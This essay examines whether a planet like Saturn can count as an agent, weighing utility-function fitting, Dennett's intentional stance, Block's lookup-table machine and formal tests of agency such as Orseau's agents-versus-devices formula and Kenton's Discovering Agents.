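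The commenter SilasBarta replied that he could describe any object this way. A planet "should" change its velocity as the laws of motion require, and it "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different positions or masses. He thought this description made the model hardly any more complicated. The bit count supports this, since *m* may be quite small.

Yet Barta rejected a similar claim about computers. When someone suggested that a suitable decoding would reveal almost any pattern of information processing in a rock, he answered that a model of the rock as a computer must contain everything in a model of it as just a rock, plus more. The same objection could apply to a model of a planet as an agent, but Barta thought agents were different because the laws of physics already form a network of counterfactuals, or claims about what would happen if things were otherwise.

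Another commenter explained the "coulds" differently. He defined an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences, so what it "could" do is whatever it considers doing. A planet doesn't consider any options. Astronomers can work out that Saturn would move differently if Jupiter were heavier, but no process inside Saturn makes that calculation.

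Barta answered that physics leaves a person no more freedom than a planet. It may be true that you could jump off a cliff if you wanted to, even if it is physically impossible that you will. The physicist Tom Murphy argues similarly in *Decisions, Decisions* that either electrons and bats both make decisions by the same rules, or neither makes free ones. He does think living things differ in one way, because an ant's decisions affect whether it survives and reproduces, whereas a hurricane's change of course does not affect whether there will be more hurricanes.

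Barta and Murphy are right that the same physics covers everything, but it doesn't follow that everything makes decisions. Digestion also obeys the laws of physics, and that doesn't mean planets digest. Suppose a woman at the edge of a cliff imagines falling and steps back. The laws of physics may have determined in advance that she would step back, but imagining the fall was still part of what caused her to do it. As another commenter on Salamon's outline pointed out, although events that never happen don't exist, representations of them do and can contribute to a decision.

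This answer requires us to look inside a system, and some people on the thread doubted that we know what to look for. One objected that people are made of meat, and that any theory on which they have preferences should imply that a tree or a rock has some too, however ridiculous. His example was someone who has just died in 3000 BC, when nobody could revive them. Such a person affects the world no more than a tree does, so any difference between the two must lie in their internal structure, and he wanted a rigorous account of it. Vladimir Nesov saw no salient distinction between agents and jumbles of wires, and described an agent as a highly compressed version of a look-up table. But the law of motion also compresses a table of Saturn's positions, so compressibility can't be what makes something an agent.

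Nobody on the thread produced a rigorous account of agency. That matters for trees, and perhaps for the newly dead, but less for Saturn, because a vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides.

Barta suggested that a planet prefers whatever minimises its free energy, a quantity that chemists use to predict which reactions will happen by themselves. His opponent doubted that free energy had much to do with orbits. He added that many different functions reach a maximum or minimum on the same path, and that nothing marks one of them as the planet's preference. In the thread's best-known example, the planet wants to be a whale but cannot become one, and its orbit does not rule this out. Barta conceded that he had no evidence against this, but said that a planet had not identified being a whale as a goal to pursue.

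If physics leaves Saturn only one path, that path is the best available under every utility function. This holds even if being a whale is worth a million and everything else is worth nothing. Someone describing an object as an agent can therefore make any path come out best by choosing the utilities, or make any utilities fit by restricting the options. The whale example shows that Saturn's orbit is no evidence for one preference over another, which is consistent with Saturn having no preferences.

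We can learn about people by changing the options they think they have. For example, we can tell the diner who thinks the soup has run out that there is some left, and see what he does. He chooses among the dishes he thinks he can have, and our remark adds one to them. Barta could object that physics leaves the diner only one path, as it does Saturn. But moving a large mass close to Saturn would change its path without giving it any more options to compare.

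Barta's opponent also accused him of confusing a mathematical form of the laws of physics with a preference. Principles like least action apply to people too, and have nothing to do with what they want. For example, a man falling off a ladder follows a path that makes the action stationary, even though he doesn't want to fall.

### Obeying a law and following a rule

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a related contrast between planets and organisms that follow rules. Under Kepler's laws, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. Planets conform to these laws, but nothing in a planet represents them. Fodor holds that when an organism follows a rule, a representation of the rule is one of the causes of what it does.

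A chess player moves her bishop diagonally because she has learned the rule. If she forgot it, or learned it wrongly, she would move it differently. Nothing in Saturn corresponds to her knowledge, and Saturn would follow the same elliptical orbit even if nobody knew Kepler's laws.

But representing a law is not enough to make something an agent. The computer that runs a planetarium stores Kepler's laws and uses them to work out where to project Saturn, but this doesn't give it a wish to put Saturn anywhere. Fodor's condition may also be too strict. A cyclist leans further into a bend the faster she is going, and she is still acting even though she may have no representation, conscious or otherwise, of the rule that relates speed to lean. She may need to represent only the bend and her wish to get round it. So Fodor has found a real difference between the chess player and Saturn, but that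 difference is not enough to define agency.

### From souls to forces

Astronomers once literally believed that minds moved the planets. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains the motions of the heavens by movers that do not themselves move, the first of which causes motion as an object of love does. He counts fifty-five movers, or forty-seven on another reckoning, one for each of the spheres that he thought carried the planets around. In *On the Heavens*, he tells readers to think of the stars as having life and action, rather than as mere bodies.

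Johannes Kepler started from a similar idea. The outer planets have further to go than the inner ones, and they also travel more slowly. Saturn covers about 10 kilometres a second, compared with about 30 for the Earth. In *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596), Kepler considered two explanations: either each planet has a moving soul, which is weaker the further the planet is from the Sun, or a single soul in the Sun moves them all and has less effect at a distance. In a note to the 1621 edition, he told readers to replace "soul" with "force". He had reasoned that this moving cause grows weaker with distance, as sunlight does, and so must be something bodily.

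Kepler wrongly thought that the force pushed the planets along their orbits, and as late as 1619 he still believed that the Earth had a soul. But he had a good reason for replacing souls with a force in his explanation of the planets' motion, because if the strength of the cause depended only on distance, what a soul might want made no difference.

Someone who gives Saturn's path a utility of 1 can't be mistaken in the way Aristotle and the young Kepler were. If Saturn left its orbit tomorrow and headed for Neptune, he would give that path a utility of 1 instead. His claim may sound like Aristotle's, but it commits him to nothing about Saturn beyond the path itself.

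### Why fitting a utility function is not enough

Saturn is a counterexample to the view that anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function is an agent. On that view, the cat stalking the bird, the fire burning the log and the log itself are all agents, so the concept no longer distinguishes acting from merely moving, as it was meant to. Someone could accept this and say that everything is an agent, but they would then need another word for what the cat has and the fire lacks, and the same questions would arise about that word.

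The result also applies to people. A woman's choices are bound to fit some utility function, so the fit alone is no evidence that she prefers anything. For the same reason, we can't show that something isn't an agent by finding that its behaviour fits no utility function. The claim that someone maximises utility becomes informative when we limit what the utilities may depend on. A man might repeatedly trade an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for the apple, paying a penny each time. His choices don't fit any utility function that depends only on his fruit and his money and ranks more money above less. They do fit one that depends on his whole history of trades, which is why money-pump arguments need a limit of this kind.

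A utility function adds nothing to our predictions of Saturn's motion, because the law of motion already supplies them, but it can be useful for other systems. "It plays to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it can help us predict moves in positions that nobody has seen before.

The case also leaves open what an agent needs besides a utility function that fits. It might have to evaluate alternatives, represent its goals, or be something whose behavior we can predict better by talking about goals. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, as the cyclist seems to. Another proposal is that an agent keeps itself in some state despite disturbances. The Earth, with its regulated climate, may fit that description better than Saturn does. Saturn's orbit gives us no reason to suppose that it has any wishes, whether to stay in orbit or to be a whale, though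 it doesn't prove that it has none.

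## Agency as a pattern that a describer can use

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief and agency, something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Treating a chess program this way helps an opponent predict its moves, but calling Saturn an agent doesn't help anyone predict its orbit.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

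Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. From what he calls the physical stance, you would use the laws of nature and the state of every part to trace the effects of your own move through the circuits to the machine's reply. This would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, you would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which you treat the computer as you would a human opponent and work out the most rational move given the rules, the aim of winning and what your opponent can know about the position.

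One person can switch between the stances. A player who has been asking what the computer wants will take the physical stance when she notices that it isn't plugged in. Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail when every part of the computer works, because a badly written program may overlook the best move.

Natural selection lets us take the intentional stance towards things that nobody designed. Suppose we find creatures quite unlike us on a distant planet. If they have evolved, they probably do roughly what helps them survive and breed. So if we find out what feeds and endangers them, we can work out what they should want and notice. Someone describing Saturn as an agent could choose Saturn's goals after seeing its path, but here the creatures' needs limit our choice of goals before we predict anything.

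In 1971 Dennett thought we would make the same predictions about the chess computer whether we called its states beliefs or something else, and he did not claim that they really were beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

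Dennett himself pointed out that if a thing is a believer whenever its behaviour fits some belief and desire, then everything is a believer. While lecturing in Oxford, he gave the example of the lectern in front of him, which we could describe as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

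Dennett answers that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict the lectern. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we picked its beliefs and desires to fit. In chess, the stance does help us predict a player's next move. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. If we can narrow 30 legal moves to six, we need log₂ 5, or about 2.3, fewer bits to specify that move alone.

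This answer makes the test comparative, and some comparisons are close. An electrician explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but can be tricked into taking a second-best path. This is a useful way to think about protecting a water pump, but a physicist doesn't need it. Dennett declines to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did, because he thinks the task would never end unless someone settled it by decree. Searle held that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality, and he thought the distinction was essential.

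### Patterns among the dots

If belief depends on the success of a way of predicting, what has the predictor found? Dennett's (1991) answer in *Real Patterns* starts with a picture 90 dots wide and 10 dots high, in which black squares alternate with white ones. A computer prints six copies and adds random noise to each, much more in some than in others.

Sending a copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. We could instead send a short description of the squares followed by a list of the dots that don't fit. For Dennett, the pattern is real if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. We can use information theory to estimate how long the list of exceptions must be.

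| Dots changed by noise | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the squares still saves space when one dot in four is wrong, but when half are wrong it saves nothing and the pattern has gone. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are like the squares, in that they describe people imperfectly but far more briefly than an account of every nerve cell would. Two describers may also prefer different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, without either being wrong.

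A system counts as an agent only if describing it in terms of goals works better than describing it without them. Being a real pattern is not enough, because Saturn's orbit is a real pattern too.

### Five moves towards the cheese

We can put numbers on this comparison. Suppose a mouse in a maze makes five moves, each with four possible directions, and each time it takes the only direction that brings it closer to some cheese. One hypothesis is that it is heading for one of 16 squares, all equally likely beforehand, and takes the right direction nine times out of ten. The probability of what we saw is then

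1/16 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.037

The rival hypothesis is that the mouse follows a table that lists a randomly chosen direction for every square. The probability of the five moves is then (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. If we thought the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, the probability that the mouse has a goal is now 0.037/(0.037 + 0.001), or about 97%.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, generalise this sum. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Given equal starting probabilities,

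P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over many possible goals, each with a weight fixed in advance, and M_d is the same average over many possible devices. The agents in M_g plan well but sometimes make mistakes. Orseau and colleagues specify which kinds of mistakes, because otherwise a describer could reconcile almost any goal with the behaviour by inventing mistakes to fit.

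The experimenters tried the formula on a triangle that followed paths they had chosen around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents they considered wanted to reach one of the balloons. The devices reacted only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move. The device model also learned the triangle's habits as it went along, so it was a much stronger rival than the mouse's random table.

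| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because it was long and hard to explain without a goal. The random path was classified as a device, though neither description predicted it well. The formula only compares the two descriptions, so a high score for one may just mean that the other predicts the path even less well.

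On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When Orseau and colleagues required agents to keep a single goal throughout, the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to 1. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to 1. The second comparison seems fairer, since people do change their minds and the formula penalizes each change. But the triangle's path was the same in both, so the results differed because of what the describers assumed an agent could be like.

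The rival explanation matters just as much for the mouse. Suppose its route ran three squares along one wall and then two along the next. A mouse that goes straight until it meets a wall, and then always turns the same way, would take the same route. There are eight such habits, given four starting directions and two ways to turn. If the mouse follows its habit nine times in ten, the probability of the five moves is 1/8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.074. That is twice the figure for the goal, so the probability that the mouse has a goal drops from 97% to 33%.

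We can then put a barrier in the maze at a point where the habit would take the mouse right but the shortest way to the cheese is left. Going left has a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and about 0.03 under the habit hypothesis, where the three directions other than right share the remaining 0.1. If the mouse goes left, that one move raises the probability of a goal to 93%.

### The same sum for Saturn

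Saturn can pass the easy version of this test. One hypothesis for the ten observations of Saturn in twelve sectors is that it wants to follow an itinerary with a starting sector and a fixed number of sectors to move each time. There are 12 × 12 = 144 such itineraries, so the record has a probability of 1/144 under this hypothesis. A random table gives it a probability of about 1 in 62 billion. The test would therefore favor calling Saturn an agent by about 430 million to 1.

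The serious rival to agency is that Saturn moves by a regular rule without wanting to, since nobody thinks it moves according to a random table. This hypothesis covers the same 144 itineraries and also gives the record a probability of 1/144, so the observations favour neither hypothesis. If we also halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of length, agency becomes the less probable one, because the instruction to maximise takes *m* extra bits. If *m* is 10, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against Saturn being an agent.

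Barriers don't help the case for calling Saturn an agent either. A list of the mouse's habits has to keep growing to predict how it will get round every possible barrier, while "it wants the cheese" stays the same length. But the law of gravity already covers what Saturn would do if we brought another planet near it. A goal more like the mouse's, such as reaching a certain place, doesn't fit Saturn, because it passes through every place on its orbit without stopping.

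But the mouse's advantage over Saturn depends partly on the describer's choices. "It wants to win at Go" is a very short description of a program that plays Go, as Orseau and colleagues point out, but we can predict moves from it only if we have a way to find good ones. Their formula doesn't count the planning that agent hypotheses require. If we weight all computable hypotheses by their length, a device hypothesis can include a planner of its own, so the agent hypothesis's advantage can't exceed the length of that planner. If we penalize computing time instead, the penalty covers planning by devices but not by agents, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, but the describer has to choose how heavy, because nothing about the mouse determines it.

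### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Another approach is to look at a system's internal states and ask whether they could be beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a kind of decision problem known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world has a hidden state, the agent receives clues about it, and the agent's actions bring rewards and affect what happens next. Their test goes roughly as follows:

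1. Give each internal state *m* of the machine a belief ψ(*m*), which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states.
2. Whenever an input moves the machine from *m* to *m*′, check that ψ(*m*′) is the belief that someone who started with ψ(*m*) should have after that input, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.
3. Check that what the machine does in state *m* is the best action for someone with the belief ψ(*m*).

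Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. We read this number as the machine's credence that the world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. Suppose it is 0.5. The machine then takes action 2, after which, in the decision problem, condition 1 has a probability of 0.45. Next it receives input 1, which has a probability of 0.9 in condition 1 and 0.4 in condition 2. By Bayes' rule, its credence in condition 1 should now be

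(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The equation that runs the machine doesn't refer to credences, but it also changes the number from 0.5 to 0.648. The two calculations give the same result for every other number and input. The machine switches to action 1 when its number falls below 0.1188, which is where someone solving the problem should switch.

Biehl and Virgo require a machine's beliefs to be consistent, but not correct. A machine that counts as a rain forecaster still counts as one if someone feeds it random numbers instead of barometer readings. The requirements can also be too easy to meet. For any deterministic machine, we can treat the hidden state of the world as a copy of the machine's own internal state and say that the machine is always certain what the hidden state is. If we reward it for whatever it does in each state, it always acts optimally. A computer simulation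 of Saturn counts as an agent in this way.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) present a similar result about behaviour in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, with proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They interpret a system as trying to make some event happen at least once in the environment it believes it is in. A system's behaviour can be the single best way to succeed in some such environment if and only if that behaviour is deterministic. We can always interpret a deterministic system as believing that one wrong move would permanently ruin its chances.

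McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to Orseau's approach, because it means that agents don't behave in a distinctive way that we could test for. It does rule out a test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour. But Orseau's formula calculates how probable the behaviour was, given goals weighted in advance, and a goal that specifies every move would have a tiny weight. The formula can therefore still be used, but its results depend on the weights. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't distinguish a natural attribution from a silly one, and that this leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea.

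They also found that the beliefs we attribute can be odd. For example, suppose a deaf robot has to ring a bell at least once. Its first attempt has a 90% chance of working, and if it works, only the left-hand button will ring the bell after that. If it fails, only the right-hand button will. The robot should press the right-hand button next, because if the first attempt worked it has nothing left to gain. It is then acting as if it were certain that the right-hand button works, although the evidence makes this only 10% likely. Its behaviour also fits a description in which it has ordinary beliefs and doesn't care about a second ring.

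### Whether agency is in the eye of the beholder

If describers choose the rivals, the weights and the interpretation, agency may seem to belong to them rather than to what they describe. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts to its circumstances, and they argue that whether something meets each condition depends on a prior choice. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. We could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A machine that always gives the same answer to the same input adapts in the sense that it responds to its inputs, though the way it responds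 never changes.

Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame, and leave a formal definition and a proof for later work. Their examples show that we need to choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. A train's speed also depends on a frame. It may be 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to a passenger, but the passenger doesn't decide either figure. We can describe the broken thermostat by saying "it always sets 20 degrees", and we lose nothing by leaving out the goal. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one way to choose between frames, and Dennett would agree.

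Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't tell from the mouse's wandering whether it is looking for some. This limits what we can learn from that maze, but we could learn more by adding cheese. Their harder question is which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could keep drawing finer distinctions forever.

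Dennett thinks people's desires are often indefinite in the same way. In one of his jokes, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks, "How many?" The customer wants beans, but not any particular number of them. If he can still want beans, the mouse can want cheese even if we can't say exactly what would satisfy it.

Dennett's main reply to the charge is that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it works. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles involved, without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything. They predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But he or someone else could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed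 something real.

He then has a Martian compete with a human at prediction. They both overhear Mrs Gardner on the phone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working out, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a crash. The Martian can't see how the human made the prediction, because it lacks the idea of a person who wants to do what he has promised.

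This reply shows that the patterns are there whether or not anyone looks for them, but not that they are patterns of belief. Raindrops can land on a mountainside in countless different ways and all end up in the same lake, but they don't want to get there, just as Searle's water doesn't want to reach the bottom of the hill. The shape of the ground explains where the rain goes, whereas no other explanation of what Mrs Gardner's husband does is remotely as short as the one based on his beliefs. So Dennett needs to compare explanations as well as point to the pattern, and how good another explanation has to be before it replaces talk of beliefs is partly up to us.

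Dennett can accept this in unclear cases. When people deceive themselves, for example, he holds that there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and that two accounts of them may be equally good. It is harder to accept that whether something is an agent at all could depend on which explanations we compare. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises this objection, and prefers theories that explain how a system starts its own actions and sets its own goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes, more weakly than Dennett, that the usefulness of calling something an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. This seems about right for the mouse, since the evidence can be strong even if its exact strength depends on which rival explanations we consider. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also recommends the intentional stance as a way to predict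 AI agents, while treating exact definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems to have the pattern without the beliefs. Its programmers record every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When you type a sentence, the machine finds all the recordings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it picks again from the recordings that match the conversation so far. It could talk as well as any person for an hour. Block thinks it has no intelligence at all, and that you are admiring the intelligence of its programmers.

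We can predict this machine from the intentional stance. You can expect it to say Paris if you ask it for the capital of France, and to object if you insult it. So if being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs, the machine has them.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If you had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the recordings would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett makes a related point about the brain in *True Believers*, though he doesn't discuss Block there. When engineers make a system do a little more, its internal complexity tends to grow enormously, yet the brain is compact and can keep learning new words and skills. It must therefore represent things in some efficient way that can be extended without limit. This is a good reason to think that anything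 we actually meet that talks this well isn't using a table. But Block's claim is about what intelligence is, so he only needs such a machine to be possible.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, that the machine's use of language shows its lack of intelligence, not its internal workings. For instance, the machine might struggle if you asked what you were holding up or what had happened that morning. But Block could give it a camera and a far larger table, with an answer for every possible sequence of pictures. If tables can be any size, it is hard to find behaviour that a table couldn't produce.

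The mathematical tests don't rule out the machine either. Orseau's formula uses only inputs and outputs, so it gives the same probability of agency to the machine and to a person who says the same things. Biehl and Virgo's test also uses internal states, but the machine's only internal state is a record of the conversation so far. We could pair each record with the beliefs that a reasonable person would have after that conversation. These beliefs would follow Bayes' rule because we would have used it to work them out. The machine would then pass the test if its programmers had chosen the best reply every time.

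A proposal by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse (2021) may do better. He suggests that a system really has a pattern only if a short program can read the pattern off the system's physical states. Biehl and Virgo's one-number machine passes this test because the number is the credence. A program that read beliefs off Block's machine would need to understand the conversation, so it would probably be long. But we don't know how long a program would have to be to read beliefs off a brain.

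*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure from supplemented interpretationism. On the pure view, anything we can interpret as having certain beliefs has them. On the supplemented view, it must also meet some further condition. Dennett could rule out Block's machine by requiring that a believer not get its answers from a table, but he would then have to give up the claim that predictability is all there is to belief. Or he could accept that the machine has beliefs, as his claim in *True Believers* implies. This is consistent, but it means that a machine can have opinions about France without ever having worked anything out. The pattern in its conversation is real, as is the pattern in what a character in a novel says. In both cases someone else did the thinking beforehand, and we can find that out only by asking how the words were produced.

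## Agency as a way in which a system is organised

Block's talking machine passes every test based on what it says, so anyone who wants to exclude it has to look at how it works. Several researchers define agency by how a system is put together and what it would do if conditions changed, but they disagree about which feature matters.

| What the system must do | Person | Thermostat | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|
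| Reach the same few outcomes despite disturbances | Yes | Yes, together with the heater and the room | No |
| Change its policy if its actions had different effects | Yes | Only together with its designers | No |
| Keep itself going by regulating its dealings with its surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Model the world and compare its options | Yes | No | No |

### Ending up in the same place

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, and still does so if something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and keeps changing it in small steps that reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² is 2. If you overwrite the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421.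 Flint treats every number as a possible starting point. That isn't quite right, because from −1 the same steps lead to minus the square root of 2, but the set of starting points that lead to the positive root is still large.

People also pass this test. Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If you knock down some walls at night, they will rebuild them the next day and still finish the house. A thermostat, its heater and its room pass as one system, because the room returns to 20 degrees after someone opens and shuts a window.

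An orbiting body fails the test because, as Flint points out, a satellite that is nudged takes up a new orbit and doesn't return to the old one. The same is true of Saturn. Later in the essay, he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. This conflicts with his earlier claim, which is correct for an ideal orbit.

A ball in a bowl meets the definition because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever you put it. It settles only because of friction. In a frictionless bowl it would roll back and forth for ever, and a push would permanently change how far it rolled. Saturn is like the frictionless ball, because it loses hardly any energy as it moves through nearly empty space. Few people would say that friction gives a ball a goal. *Defining optimization*, which lists hard cases for such definitions, classes examples like the ball as "boring optimization".

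Flint accepts that the ball optimizes weakly. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier in its way. For Flint, the more kinds of disturbance a system can overcome, the more strongly it optimizes. But he doesn't equate optimization with agency. He calls a tree an optimizing system because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, but he doesn't consider it a goal-directed agent.

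He suggests we may get closer to agency by asking whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top instead. Without the robot, no change that small would make the ball end up somewhere else. A thermostat does well by this standard because turning a dial changes its target.

### Changing course when the effects change

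Flint doesn't say how to find the agent within an optimizing system, and thinks the question often has no answer. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to answer it with experiments. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

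The main example is a mouse in the middle of an icy row of three squares. It tries to go left or right, and with a probability of 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can work out what the mouse should do if we move the cheese or change how slippery the ice is.

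| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the changes, will try left in the second and third cases. Kenton and colleagues then check that the mouse is responding because of what its choice leads to. If we carried the mouse to a random square whatever it tried, it would have no reason to try anything different when we moved the cheese. They can also find out what the mouse wants only as a means to something else. If getting cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only for the sake of the cheese.

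We can apply the same check to Saturn, which they don't discuss. If we bring a large mass close to Saturn, Saturn's path changes. Suppose that Saturn pulled on nothing, so that its position made no difference to the mass or anything else. The mass would still change Saturn's path. Saturn responds to what acts on it regardless of what effects its own movements have.

The thermostat isn't an agent by itself. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They conclude much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process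 would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy usually wouldn't change.

This test has an advantage over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of description lengths. When a system has only two possible actions, there is hardly anything to compress, but we can still see whether it switches actions when their effects change.

A person, however, adapts only if she finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by letting the system learn from repeated trials, but someone has to decide how long the learning may take and what else may change in the meantime. A moth that circles a lamp may never learn to avoid it. If lamps kill enough moths over many generations, the survivors' descendants may avoid lamps, and then natural selection and the moths together would seem to be an agent. The proof that the method finds exactly the right agents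 also assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change. People often don't, and someone who sticks to an old habit may still be an agent.

### Keeping oneself going

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) also ask where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, but they don't want an observer to decide. They set three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building and repairing its own membrane. It must initiate some of its interactions with those surroundings. It must also regulate this activity by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. They apply these conditions to five cases and find that only the last is an agent.

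| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium moving towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is difficult to state exactly. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the agent sometimes adjusts the conditions of its exchange with its surroundings, as a gliding bird does by tilting a wing and a cliff diver does by jumping. They don't require the agent to supply the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird is still flying somewhere even though the wind carries it. Nor do they require the body to influence the movement more than its surroundings do, because someone diving off a cliff and someone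 falling off it move in much the same way for most of the descent.

Saturn doesn't meet the third condition, because a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A bacterium can fail to find food, and if it does so for long enough it will die. Barandiaran (2025) writes in a later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. The ball is in equilibrium at the bottom of the bowl and needs to do nothing to stay there, whereas a bacterium in chemical equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

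Barandiaran and colleagues also say that we need an observer to settle what belongs to a planetary system or a clock. This is less convincing for a single planet, since gravity holds Saturn together whether or not anyone observes it. The claim seems right for a thermostat, because whether the wiring to the boiler is part of it depends only on our interest in heating. A thermostat also has no norm of its own, since only its owner suffers if the room gets too cold.

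Self-maintenance alone would be too easy a test of agency. A fire keeps itself going by drying out the wood next to it, but it doesn't burn more slowly when fuel is short. People on hunger strike are agents even though they act against their own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they accept psychological and cultural norms as well as the norms of staying alive. They don't restrict agency to living things, so a machine could qualify if its activity sustained the organisation that produced that activity.

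### Comparing possible futures

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) is about agents that imagine different actions and choose between them, which a bacterium doesn't do. These agents must be able to build a model of the world, use it to estimate what would follow from each available action, and reliably take the one with the highest expected utility.

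In an example from Adlam and colleagues, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if she rates it higher than −3. She has to use her model at least twice, once for each option, which they describe as making copies of it.

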